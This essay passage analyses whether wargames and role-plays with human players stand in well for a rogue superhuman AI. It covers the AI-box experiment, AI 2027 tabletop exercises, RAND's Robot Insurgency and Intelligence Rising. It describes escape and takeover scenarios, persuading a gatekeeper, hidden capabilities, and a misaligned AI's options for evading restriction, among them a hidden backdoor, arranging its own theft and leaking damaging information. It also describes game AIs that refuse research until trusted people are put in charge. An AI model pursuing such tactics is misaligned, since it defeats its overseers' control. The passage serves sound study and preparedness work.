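In 2002, Yudkowsky used the lower-bound argument in a role-play about whether to let a superhuman AI out of a sealed computer. Some people thought that such an AI would be harmless if its makers kept it sealed and spoke to it only by text, and they could not imagine anything it might type that would make them let it out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself. If a human could talk his way out, a superhuman AI presumably could as well.

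The two players talk over a private chat channel for at least two hours. Only the gatekeeper can release the AI, and he may resist in any way, even by dropping out of character, as long as he keeps talking. The AI player may not offer real money, make real threats, or win by a trick, such as getting the gatekeeper to type "You are out" in answer to some other question. If the AI stays in the box, its player pays the gatekeeper a small sum. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

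Yudkowsky wrote down most of these rules only after the first two games. The players in those games had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, but he says he followed the rules for the AI player anyway. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean let him out in July with $20 at stake. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports three more games, played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose.

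The role-play has one advantage over a crisis game as a test of persuasion. The AI player has to persuade an actual person, so nobody has to adjudicate whether "the AI persuades the general". But a gatekeeper who gives in to Yudkowsky loses only some money and perhaps some pride. Someone who gives in to a real AI may lose everything, and so ought to be harder to persuade. Yudkowsky did worse when the stakes were higher, which fits this explanation, but the later gatekeepers also had different motives. By his account they were mostly curious, while the first two had sincerely doubted that any AI could persuade them.

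Three wins in five games would be weak evidence even without these complications. If the five games were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the AI player's chance of winning would run from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

He has also never published the conversations. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, explained that readers would only tell themselves that the winning argument would not have worked on them. Withholding the conversations makes sense if the aim is to shake people's confidence, but it also means that outsiders cannot check whether he kept to the rules and future gatekeepers cannot learn what to watch for. The only hint he has given is that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way". Other people have since played the game, including Tuxedage, who found Yudkowsky's rules lacking and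 wrote a modified set in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*.

The wins in the games with Russell and McFadzean refute the claim that no text conversation could ever get a determined gatekeeper to open the box. The losses count for little against the view that a superhuman AI would get out. If a human player's result is only a lower bound on what such an AI could do, supporters of that view can always say that a better persuader would have won, so no run of failures by human players could ever refute it.

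### A refutation that specialists did not foresee

Mathematics provides a cleaner example of a strong searcher finding what specialists had missed. In October 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition lists a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has its listed value. The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes up to 2^n attempts.

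Cleverer methods existed, but Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that they could only go so far. For some constant c greater than zero, every method would need at least 2^(cn) steps. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's algorithm needs, apart from a much smaller factor, only about

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough n the exponent falls below cn, whatever c is. Anthropic released a refutation of its own. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research version of its Claude model discovered it.

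Researchers had derived many other results from the hypothesis. One was that checking every group of k points is essentially the best possible way to find k points in a network that are all connected to each other. This may still be true, but the proof relied on the hypothesis, which is false.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, had discussed such assumptions in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), where his examples included a stronger version of this hypothesis. He admitted that nobody could be completely confident in them, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. Ten years is arguably not the near future, so this was not a serious mistake. He is more critical of his own foresight about AI. In 2022 he had described his dream of a system that could fill in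 the details of his informal proofs. In his blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that he "failed to imagine" that AI would be finding the proofs itself in less than five years, and that he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

Specialists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days after the algorithm appeared, although nobody had found one in the previous 27 years.

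The refutation is good evidence that experts' lists have gaps which a stronger searcher can find. It is weaker evidence about a contest, because a puzzle stays the same while someone works on it, whereas officials who notice an intrusion can change the passwords. Failed attempts at a proof also do little harm. Earlier that month OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, but Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. A rogue AI whose plans failed nine times out of ten would probably attract attention.

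A surprising discovery may also be useless in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list), more than any computer could store. The AI in a crisis game needs a plan that works on the actual machines and people in its way. It would also have to act without the kind of help that the mathematicians' AI had from Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, because no such program can confirm in advance that a general will believe a lie.

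## The view that the games can err in either direction

In a crisis game, the adjudicator decides whether, for example, a general believes the AI player's lie. If the adjudicator lets enough bad plans succeed, a weak AI player can do better in the game than a superhuman AI would do in reality. People who stress this can accept Vinge's principle in full and still deny that a weaker AI player must make the game too mild.

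Suppose the AI player tries to get a copy of the AI out of a laboratory by sending a technician a forged order from his boss. In reality, this plan would work 10% of the time. The adjudicator has heard that the AI is superhuman, so he gives the plan a 60% chance. A real superhuman AI might have had a better plan that would work 40% of the time. The AI then escapes more often in the game than in reality, even though the player's plan is worse.

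Let r be the chance that the adjudicator gives the player's plan, s that plan's true chance, and a the true chance of the real AI's plan. The game's error is then

r − a = (r − s) + (s − a) = (0.6 − 0.1) + (0.1 − 0.4) = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2

The lower-bound argument implies that s is no greater than a, so the skill gap, s − a, can only make the game understate the threat, but the argument doesn't limit the adjudicator's error, r − s. Even with a generous ruling, the game can still understate the threat. An adjudicator who gave the forged order a 20% chance would double its true chance, and the game would still understate the threat by 20 percentage points.

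Small errors in an adjudicator's estimates compound when a plan has several steps. If each of four steps would succeed 60% of the time, the whole plan would work about 13% of the time. An adjudicator who gives each step an 80% chance would put the plan's chance at 41%, and one who gives each step 40% would put it under 3%.

### Adjudicators with nothing to go on

Errors of this size are plausible because adjudicators have little to check their rulings against. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that the usual methods become unreliable on new problems for which there is little experience or data. His examples are information warfare and a regional nuclear conflict, and a rogue AI seems at least as new as either.

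He blames two mistakes in particular. One is treating adjudicators as impartial controllers when they are the dominant players. The other is treating the players' decisions as the game's main output. If an adjudicator lets the AI disable the telephone network on the first turn, the officials must make every later decision for a country without telephones. An analyst who records only the officials' decisions will miss the adjudicator's ruling, which mattered most.

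Adjudicators also have to work fast. One player in an AI exercise lasting more than six hours wished he could trust it to respond accurately to people's creative strategies, but felt it was limited by the time the game master had to improvise rulings. The Endgame, a live game for about 40 people that D. Scott Phoenix tested in Berkeley, had no rules for money, computing power or other resources. A team could declare that it was releasing a new model or launching a cyberattack, and the game master alone decided whether to allow it.

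### The AI Futures Project exercise

The best-known exercise of this kind, in which Adler played the AI, comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*. The standard version begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human. China has stolen a copy and is close behind. The designers chose this date because they think it is the last point at which their forecast is anywhere near robust. Other groups also run the game, with variations. A session that the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance announced as *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* begins in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee.

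In the Montréal version, players take the roles of the US government, the leading AI company's management, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. They are supposed to act as their characters realistically would, given what those characters know and want. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, and a session lasts three to four hours. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain.

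A random draw, not the AI player, sets the AI's values from a range that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. The AI also gains abilities without having to earn them during play. As Adler explains, they grow at the pace forecast in *AI 2027* and include skill at training even stronger AIs.

This schedule makes up for some of the AI player's weakness. Adler didn't need to know how to design a better AI, because his character could do it once the schedule allowed. If the schedule makes the AI a superhuman persuader by the fourth turn, a facilitator may let it win over the general even though nobody at the table can think of what it would say. The ending then depends less on the AI player's skill and more on whether the forecast is right. A forecast that makes the AI too capable too early will make the game overstate the threat, even if the player is ordinary.

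The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #92*, describes how much dice rolls and timing mattered in an early version. He played the head of OpenAI until a die roll settled a power struggle over a merged national AI project, then switched to playing Elon Musk. The game ended well, but "only because" the roll for the AI's values had come out almost ideal. He thinks misaligned values are far more likely in such a scenario and would have made the game end badly. He also found that the results depended heavily on when certain abilities arrived, especially superhuman persuasion.

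The proportion of games that end well therefore depends partly on the odds the designers set for drawing an aligned AI. Suppose the humans come off well in 90% of games with an aligned AI and 20% of games with a misaligned one. If the AI is aligned in half of the games, 55% of games end well. If it is aligned in only 10% of them, 27% end well, though nobody plays any worse.

### Two games with opposite endings

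The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa took part in two of these exercises. The humans easily won one, and the AIs easily won the other. The main difference in the set-up was which government was cautious and competent.

In the game that the humans won, the US government was much more worried about AI and much more capable than the players expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the pause worked. In the other game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government had these qualities, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. Most other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to.

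Kwa attributes the result to bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can still win the race to build advanced AI, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the game the humans won, China tried a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In "Optimal China", where China had to propose the deal, it had nothing to offer an American government that didn't care about the risk.

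Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought the Chinese side could have been bolder and pushed for a deal earlier. He agreed that its position was difficult and said he would like to try the scenario again. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. If he is right that China could have played better, the AIs' easy victory may be partly due to one human player's weak play. The game would then make humanity's prospects look worse than they would be in a real crisis with the same starting point.

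Two games are a small sample, and they weren't a controlled experiment, since the AI's goals can change from one draw to the next. But the AIs won easily without a superhuman mind behind them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that having a human play the AI always makes the game mild.

Persuasion played a large part. Kwa concluded that an AI could take over by persuasion quite early, when it was very persuasive but not yet superhumanly so, because everyone of any strategic importance would need AI advisers. The AIs could then exploit every conflict between the humans. An obedient AI with bad values could also become dangerous if the people it advised rewrote its instructions to suit those values.

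But the way these games are adjudicated makes Kwa unsure that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in the games. An AI player who only has to announce that they persuaded someone will succeed more often than one who has to persuade them. The AI-box role-plays didn't have this problem.

Mowshowitz considers it absurd that humans could already be close to the limit of persuasion. He imagines an AI that starts by imitating the best human persuaders, then adds perfect attention to every signal, unlimited time to think and the ability to rehearse the conversation on simulated people. He admits that his arguments for this convinced nobody. He may be right, but a facilitator needs to know something more specific, such as whether an AI in the summer of 2027 could turn this President against this adviser within a month.

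### The game in which the players unplugged every server

The game with the unplugged servers is an extreme case because it ended before anyone had to rule on the AI's decisive moves. The players in Washington, who included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials, shut down AI worldwide and still judged that they had lost to a copy of the AI hiding on a few computers.

To reach that verdict, the players had to assume that the shutdown would take months, long enough for a copy of the AI to escape. They also had to assume that an AI confined to a few machines could still think well enough to outwit governments that were now looking for it, and that it could acquire more machines just after the world had switched its servers off. Nobody had to say whom the AI would deceive or which system it would break into.

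By Vinge's principle, the players couldn't be expected to name a superhuman AI's best plan, so their failure to name one isn't evidence against the verdict that the AI would win. It isn't evidence for the verdict either, because they would have been just as unable to name a winning plan if none existed. A player who gave a hidden superintelligence an 80% chance of winning before this discussion should have given it the same chance afterwards.

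The participant who described the game points to another assumption, that the rogue AI would have no AI rivals. When the players unplugged everything, they also switched off any AI that might have fought it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that if developers align their AIs, those AIs could compete for power as effectively as rogue ones, and the side with more resources would have the advantage. The participant has doubts about this, partly because it might require people to hand control of the conflict to their own AIs. Still, whether the rogue AI has rivals could matter as much as how clever it is.

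Scenario writers can decide the matter before play begins. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises said that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. According to Smith and colleagues, they said this because the AI had already spread so far through computer systems, which the writers had decided in advance. All four groups received the same script, so their agreement can't confirm that an AI would spread that far. RAND ran the exercises to find out what officials would want to have ready, and a severe script is reasonable for that purpose.

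### Errors about what the AI wants

Vinge's principle concerns ability, meaning how well an agent pursues its goals. A game can also be wrong about motive, meaning what those goals are, and a more skilled AI player wouldn't correct that error.

Some games fix the AI's motive in advance. In the role-playing game described in *The Treacherous Turn is finished*, the players act as one or more misaligned AIs, and the game master controls the humans who try to stop them. This is a sensible way to practise thinking like an attacker, but how often the AI wins is not evidence of how likely a real AI is to attack.

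When the AI's goals vary, players sometimes do things that wouldn't fit a thriller. In one exercise, all the AIs were misaligned and refused to build more capable successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them. In another game, an American AI refused to do further research until its company put people the AI trusted in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. In a third, an aligned AI kept hiding what it could do. The other Western players were horrified and took it for an enemy, but its player explained afterwards that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition.

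The AI's motives in these games could be unrealistic without being too hostile. One participant thought his group's game was too optimistic because of the mixture of values the AI started with.

Fiction is probably one source of such errors, since nobody has encountered a superhuman AI but most players have seen them in films. People who think seriously about the subject use fiction too. In a comment quoted beneath *AI #92*, the writer Scott Alexander recommends R. Scott Bakker's *Prince of Nothing* novels to anyone who wants to picture a superhuman manipulator. A novel can help a player imagine what such a character might be able to do, but it is a poor guide to an AI's goals, because a story needs conflict and an AI that simply did its job wouldn't provide any.

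One reader of Kwa's account objected that the future would probably contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals. He expected most of those goals to come from each user's or company's instructions, even when the underlying model is the same. If so, a game with a single AI player may make the AIs far too united, because copies that one person controls never betray each other.

Kokotajlo replied that the game did include many factions, but that computing power was very unevenly distributed. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres, which all had essentially the same instructions, made up about 20% of the world's AIs at first and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions held about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. He therefore thinks it reasonable to model the world as one to four AI factions and many minor ones that can cause trouble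 and issue warnings. In Kwa's game, AIs with different instructions often conflicted, so the AI player didn't treat them as a single mind.

Having one person play a whole faction also causes the opposite error, which is to underestimate what the faction could do. A million copies of an AI could work on a million problems at once, but the player has half an hour to think of a few things for them to do.

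A stand-in can be both less capable and more hostile than a real AI. Suppose the AI player always attempts a takeover and succeeds 20% of the time, while a real AI would attempt one in only 10% of crises but succeed in 90% of its attempts. Takeovers then happen in 20% of games and 9% of real crises, so the game overstates the danger even though its AI is far less capable. If the real AI would attempt a takeover in half of all crises, takeovers happen in 45% of them, and the game understates the danger. An analyst can avoid this problem by asking only what would happen if an AI attempted a takeover, but then can't present the game's result as the chance that a takeover will occur.

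### Attacks that nobody proposed

People who think the games understate the threat can grant that adjudicators are often generous. They reply that an adjudicator can raise the forged order's chance of success from 10% to 60%, but can't rule on an attack that nobody in the room has thought of.

The AI Futures Project's own games provide some evidence for this reply. *AI 2027* includes an ending in which the company discovers that its AI, Agent-4, is misaligned and restricts it in time. A reader asked why Agent-4 had let this happen when it could have hidden a way back into the company's network, let a competitor steal a copy of it, or leaked damaging information about the employees who wanted to restrain it. One of the forecast's authors called this the best objection the group had received so far. He wasn't sure that all these strategies were low-risk, but he acknowledged that none had come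 up in the group's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. A human reader thought of all three, so a superhuman AI could presumably have found them too.

The reply is strongest when the game is meant to prepare people for particular attacks. Suppose the AI has a 40% chance of escaping in both the game and a real crisis, but in the game it escapes through forged orders and in the crisis through a flaw nobody knew about. The game's odds of escape are correct, but officials who learn from it will train technicians to check their orders and leave the flaw unfixed.

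The argument is weaker when applied to how games end. An adjudicator can allow for unknown attacks by ruling that the AI finds some way out, which is roughly what the players in Washington did for themselves. Such a ruling can easily be too generous to the AI, because nobody can check an unspecified plan for a step that would fail.

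## The view that game design can get round the problem

An adjudicator can compensate for the AI player's weakness during play by ruling that the AI finds some unspecified way out. Many designers try to deal with that weakness beforehand. Some give the AI player advantages that nobody else has, hoping that an ordinary person will then perform like a much cleverer one. Others leave the AI's choices out of the game and study only the people who have to respond to the AI.

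### Advantages for the AI player

In 2019 the US Army War College invited two dozen officers and civilian experts to work out how a wargame could represent a military AI that nobody had built. Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain*, written by one of the participants, explains why this is harder than representing a new weapon. To test aircraft carriers in a game, a designer can let some ships launch planes with a given range and chance of hitting their targets, but no comparable rule makes one side smarter.

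The participants wanted a game within ten months and had no new money, so most of their ideas need only a stopwatch, some spare rooms or an umpire who controls what each side hears.

| Device | What it imitates |
|---|---|
| The AI side gets more time for each turn | Thinking faster |
| The AI side has more players | Considering many options at once |
| The umpire tells the AI side where the pieces are now, and the other side where they were a turn or two ago | Rapid analysis of surveillance data |
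| The AI side's orders take effect at once, and the other side's a turn or two later | Automated staff work, such as drawing up timetables and supply plans |
| The AI side sits together, while the other side's commanders sit in separate rooms and communicate through the umpire | Fast, secure links between headquarters |
| The AI side posts the board online and collects suggestions from strangers | Producing a wider range of strategies |

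Designers can combine these devices. The side without the AI might know only where its pieces were last turn and be able to give them orders only for next turn. In a computerised game, the designer can also cut off that side's messages or send it false ones.

A designer can give the AI player fresher information, faster orders and better communications without requiring the player to think better. A person can see the board a turn before the opponent does, so Vinge's principle doesn't limit how well a game can imitate an AI in these ways. These advantages could matter a great deal in a crisis. If the scenario's AI can read the officials' messages, the designer can give the AI player a copy of everything the officials write, and a mediocre player might then win with obvious moves.

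The hard part is deciding how large the advantage should be, because nobody has measured how many turns of delay correspond to a given gap in intelligence. If a designer guesses too high, the AI player gets a larger advantage than a real AI would have, and the player's result is no longer a lower bound on the real AI's.

Extra time, extra players and strangers' suggestions imitate a smarter adversary's thinking by adding more human thought. Breaking Defense concedes that the available methods reduce the problem without eliminating it, because an AI's crucial advantage would be strategies that no human could think of.

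The War College's game also had a different aim from research on loss of control. Its AI would help one army fight another, and the participants hoped that senior officers who saw it at work would support a larger AI programme. A game can serve that purpose even if it gets the AI's actual moves wrong.

### A group that plays a single AI

The role-playing game The Treacherous Turn, whose rules date from 2023, relies heavily on extra players, because the whole group plays a single AI. In the introductory scenario, the AI has been good at games until now. It starts in confinement, in an unfamiliar game where expressions of human happiness count as points, and the players have to work out how to score more.

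The AI has specialisms that its players may lack, which is a little like the timetable of abilities in the AI Futures exercise. In this scenario, its specialisms include physical theory but not digital theory, although many of the obstacles are digital. Even when the AI has an ability that the players lack, they still have to decide what it should try.

Half a dozen people playing the role of one AI can pool their knowledge and notice flaws in each other's plans. But they need time to agree, and the game master will usually hear them plotting and then have to play humans who know nothing about it.

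The designers wanted the game to be fun, and the introductory scenario rewards players who take risks and attempt outlandish plans. This probably makes the AI more reckless than a real one would be, since a real AI might be shut down for good after one failed attempt.

### What extra thinking time is worth

Chess gives some idea of how far extra time can make up for less ability. The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon studied exhibitions in which Kasparov played about half a dozen strong opponents at once, with very roughly a sixth of his usual time for each move. They reported in 1996 that he played only about 100 rating points below his normal level, and concluded that a top player's strength depends much more on recognising familiar patterns than on calculating ahead.

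If cutting the time to a sixth costs 100 points, then each halving costs

100 / log₂ 6 ≈ 39

points. Suppose that each doubling of the time also gains about 40 points. Between two equal players, one with twice as much time as the other would have an expected score of 0.56, and one with ten times as much would have 0.68. To make up a gap of d points, the weaker player would need

2^(d/40)

times as much time as the stronger one. For a gap of 400 points this is 1,024 times as much, which would stretch a half-hour round to three weeks without sleep. For 800 points, the round would last about 60 years.

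These figures are rough because they extend one man's results far beyond the range that Gobet and Simon studied, and Kasparov had less time than usual rather than more. Computers seem to gain more from extra time than people do. Chess programmers have long used a rule of thumb that each doubling of a program's speed adds 50 to 70 rating points, though the gain shrinks as the program gets more time. Even at a steady 60 points per doubling, closing a 400-point gap would take about a hundred times as much time.

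Part of the gain comes from making fewer blunders. The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to look for serious mistakes in grandmasters' games. In 2003 they reported roughly five per thousand moves in slow games and seven in rapid ones.

Extra time may help a player more in a crisis game than in chess. A chess player can't look anything up during a game, but an AI player with a free week could read about how data centres are powered, or phone somebody who runs one. A designer who gives the AI player extra time should therefore probably also give them access to a library and some experts.

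### Kasparov against the World

A 1999 chess game tested time, numbers and crowdsourcing together. Microsoft invited anyone with an internet connection to help play Black against Kasparov, then world champion. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had about a day for each move, and the World, as Microsoft called the team, played whichever move received the most votes. Four young experts published recommendations for the voters. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

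The World played far better than its average member could have. Its tenth move was a new idea, a queen move suggested by 15-year-old Irina Krush, one of the four experts. Kasparov later said that he had lost control of the game at that point, and that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the number of players. Krush was a US women's champion, other strong players helped her, and the voters followed her advice for most of the game. Some voters also used chess programs. The crowd may have contributed mainly by finding its best analysts and checking their work, and a dozen well-chosen people might have done the same. The World also discussed its moves on a public bulletin board that Kasparov could read, which gave him an advantage that officials would not normally have over a rogue AI.

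If the quality of people's plans follows a bell curve, and the AI player can collect plans from many people and use the best, each tenfold increase in the crowd helps less than the one before. On average, the best of 10 plans is about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 about 2.5, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

The calculation also assumes that somebody can tell which plan is best. Voters in the chess game could rely on experts and programs to judge moves, but the person playing the AI in a crisis game may have 300 suggestions for breaking into a laboratory and no way to test any of them.

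Still, Krush's queen move shows that having more time and more people can not only prevent mistakes but also produce an idea good enough to trouble a stronger player, at least one that a well-informed person could find by persisting. Specialists missed the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years, then simplified it within days once it was found, which suggests that a large group with plenty of time sometimes misses even ideas within its reach. But most of the specialists probably believed the hypothesis, so it is unclear how many had seriously tried to refute it.

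Extra time and players therefore seem to make the AI player a better human strategist, so the game should understate the AI's ability less. That may be enough for some questions. For example, an organisation that loses to six well-briefed people with a week to prepare does not need to find out how it would do against something cleverer.

### Leaving the AI's moves out

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise takes this approach with a scripted attack by AI agents. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The officials don't learn who launched the attack until the second of the two turns, and the agents don't communicate and their goals remain unknown. RAND therefore never had to work out a superhuman AI's plans, or even its goals.

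The participants kept returning to attribution, which means identifying the attacker. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted very different responses depending on who was responsible. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. After an attack by terrorists, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread, and the United States could hardly ask for such close cooperation while mobilising against China.

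The participants therefore looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

All four groups also wanted to switch off systems that might be infected, but doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, whether they could switch those off separately, or how much harm the shutdown would do. For a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

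The government would also need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants proposed building physical switches into the machines, in case an infected one stopped responding to commands. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone network too, so the officials might have no reliable way to coordinate.

A government that cannot switch off a fleet of delivery robots has a gap in its defences, however clever the AI is. The participants could find this gap even if nobody played the AI well, or at all.

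But some of the results depend on the script more than they might seem to. In the script, the officials learn after a week that AI agents carried out the attack. A superhuman AI might instead have planted evidence against China and let the Americans act on it. Attribution would be at least as important in that case, but an agency that attributed attacks quickly could make things worse if the AI knew how to fool it. Even a no-regret response is safe only if the attacker is one of the suspects the participants considered.

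A fixed script does make comparisons easier. For instance, Smith and colleagues suggest that future participants might play the same scenario with a tool for rapid attribution. Since the AI would act as it did before, any change in the discussion would be more likely to come from the tool, although it could also come from the new participants.

The mix of participants varied a lot between runs. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In the third run, 9 of the 12 participants were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former officials. A concern that came up in all four groups was at least not limited to one profession, though RAND's analysts decided which concerns to record.

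Rich Girven, who works on the RAND series, writes that its goal is preparedness, not prediction, and that the exercises provide evidence about "the human side of AGI policy". A later report in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), covers ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, people misuse AI models to create biological threats, and an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic.

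The AI companies' private rehearsals also seem to focus on how people would react. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), the companies' leaders are preparing for the public and Washington to turn on them after a disaster, most likely a cyberattack that knocks out something like banking or the internet. Rehearsing for that backlash hardly requires knowing how the AI caused the disaster.

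### A die in place of the AI

Intelligence Rising covers the years before anyone has built an AI powerful enough to take over. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research, without knowing what the others will do. Teams can keep some actions secret. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

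When a team deploys such an AI, a dice roll settles whether it is safe. If several teams deploy one on the last turn, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe result is enough to spoil the ending. Suppose that each AI has a 70% chance of being safe and the rolls are independent. With one AI, the chance of a good ending is at most 70%. With three, it is at most

0.7³ ≈ 0.34

so a close race is dangerous even if every team is as careful as a lone developer would have been. The 70% is invented for the example.

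The die represents only whether the AI shares its makers' aims, not how it would act. After a bad roll, the facilitator doesn't have to work out how the AI defeats everyone. The designers have in effect assumed that an unsafe AI of this kind would be disastrous, so the number of bad endings can't be evidence for that assumption.

The game can provide evidence about what people do before the roll. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. No team delayed deploying its AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. At least 39 of the games included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so. The players who represented companies often spent much of the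 game telling governments how important safety was.

A real company might behave differently from the players. They had victory conditions to meet, they knew the game would end within hours, and an unsafe roll would have no consequences for them outside it. Real executives would have far more to lose, but also far more money and prestige to gain.

Some of the other findings depend more on the rules. Companies usually moved faster than governments could regulate them, but the designers had built the game so that this would happen unless governments acted early. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this pace turned out to be closer to the truth than their own forecasts.

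Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. The three facilitators who drew lessons from the game had also helped design it and run it. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the others. Facilitators also differed in how they decided whether an advanced AI was safe. Most of the players were American or European, and many were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Leaving the AI out of a game therefore doesn't remove the problem of stand-ins, because someone still has to play the Chinese leadership.

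### The argument at RAND in 1964

Schelling's colleagues in the 1964 argument over crisis games were Robert Levine and William Jones. Levine later republished the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

Levine worried that people who had played through one invented crisis might come to think it likely, because it felt more real than the crises they hadn't played. He also complained of "ersatz history", meaning scenarios far removed from present events, and "ersatz people", meaning players who don't resemble the officials they represent. He expected readers to treat a game's result as a confirmed conclusion about policy even when it had no value as evidence.

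These worries apply to Robot Insurgency even though nobody plays the AI. An official who has spent two hours on rogue agents that seize factories may prepare too much for factory seizures. The way writers construct scenarios can make this worse. H. A. DeWeerd, who worked on scenarios at RAND, argued in a 1974 article, discussed in *DeWeerd* (2007), that designers often start with the crisis they want and work backwards to the events that lead to it. The resulting crisis can be useful to discuss but unlikely to come about in that way.

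Jones defended invented history more modestly, claiming only that he could think of worse procedures, such as fighting the last war again. He thought a designer could get a perfectly plausible crisis a few years ahead by starting with today's newspapers and adding only tomorrow's equipment. RAND's AI exercises use much the same method, with scenarios set 12 to 18 months ahead in a world otherwise like the present. The method suits missiles better than AI, because a future AI may make the enemy's decisions as well as serve as its equipment.

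Schelling defended games for the interaction between players. In his view, a game needs at least two groups that make decisions separately, with neither knowing all of the other's plans or information. Such groups can misunderstand, threaten and bargain with each other, and no single person or team can produce that interaction just by thinking about it.

By Schelling's definition, Robot Insurgency isn't a game, because all the officials sit in one room and nobody opposes them. It can show what they would like to ask China for, but not how a Chinese team would understand the request. Intelligence Rising meets the definition. In the few sessions where the players agreed to slow down or develop the AI together, the facilitator sometimes asked each team privately whether it would keep the agreement, and usually at least one chose to break it.

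Schelling also thought that games could show how obvious something is. Someone who hides a face in a drawing can't judge how hard it is to find, because they already know where it is, so they have to show the drawing to somebody else. Likewise, scenario writers who know that an AI is behind a cyberattack can't judge how soon officials would suspect one, but they can give the evidence to people who don't know and see whether and when they suspect an AI. This doesn't require a superhuman player, though a superhuman AI might leave less evidence than the writers put in the scenario.

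The early crisis games taught players about their own side. The participant interviewed in the WGBH archive recalled learning that speed often mattered more than scale. A platoon might be enough if it was available within 24 hours, but commanders who had to wait would need a company, and later something larger still. Speed may well matter more than scale in containing an AI that can copy itself, too. Officials can measure how long they would take to isolate a data centre without knowing what the AI would do in the meantime.

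What a game shows about people also depends on who designed it. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes two political and military games built at RAND in the 1950s, one by the mathematicians' division and one by the social scientists'. The two groups disagreed about whether international politics was an art or a science that could be predicted with numbers, and their games reflected this. Even a game that leaves out the AI will reflect its designers' ideas about how governments work.

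### Planning against the worst case

Officials who can't predict an opponent can still prepare for the worst it could do. They list their own options and the opponent's, estimate how each combination would turn out, and choose the option whose worst result is best. Suppose that Blue, the home side, can choose defence A or defence B, that the AI can choose attack 1 or attack 2, and that higher numbers are better for Blue:

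| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Defence B | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Defence A guarantees Blue at least 6, while defence B guarantees only 5, so Blue should choose A. If the table is right, that guarantee holds even against a perfect opponent, so Blue doesn't need to know which attack the AI prefers, how it thinks or how clever it is. This is why the method seems to escape Vinge's principle.

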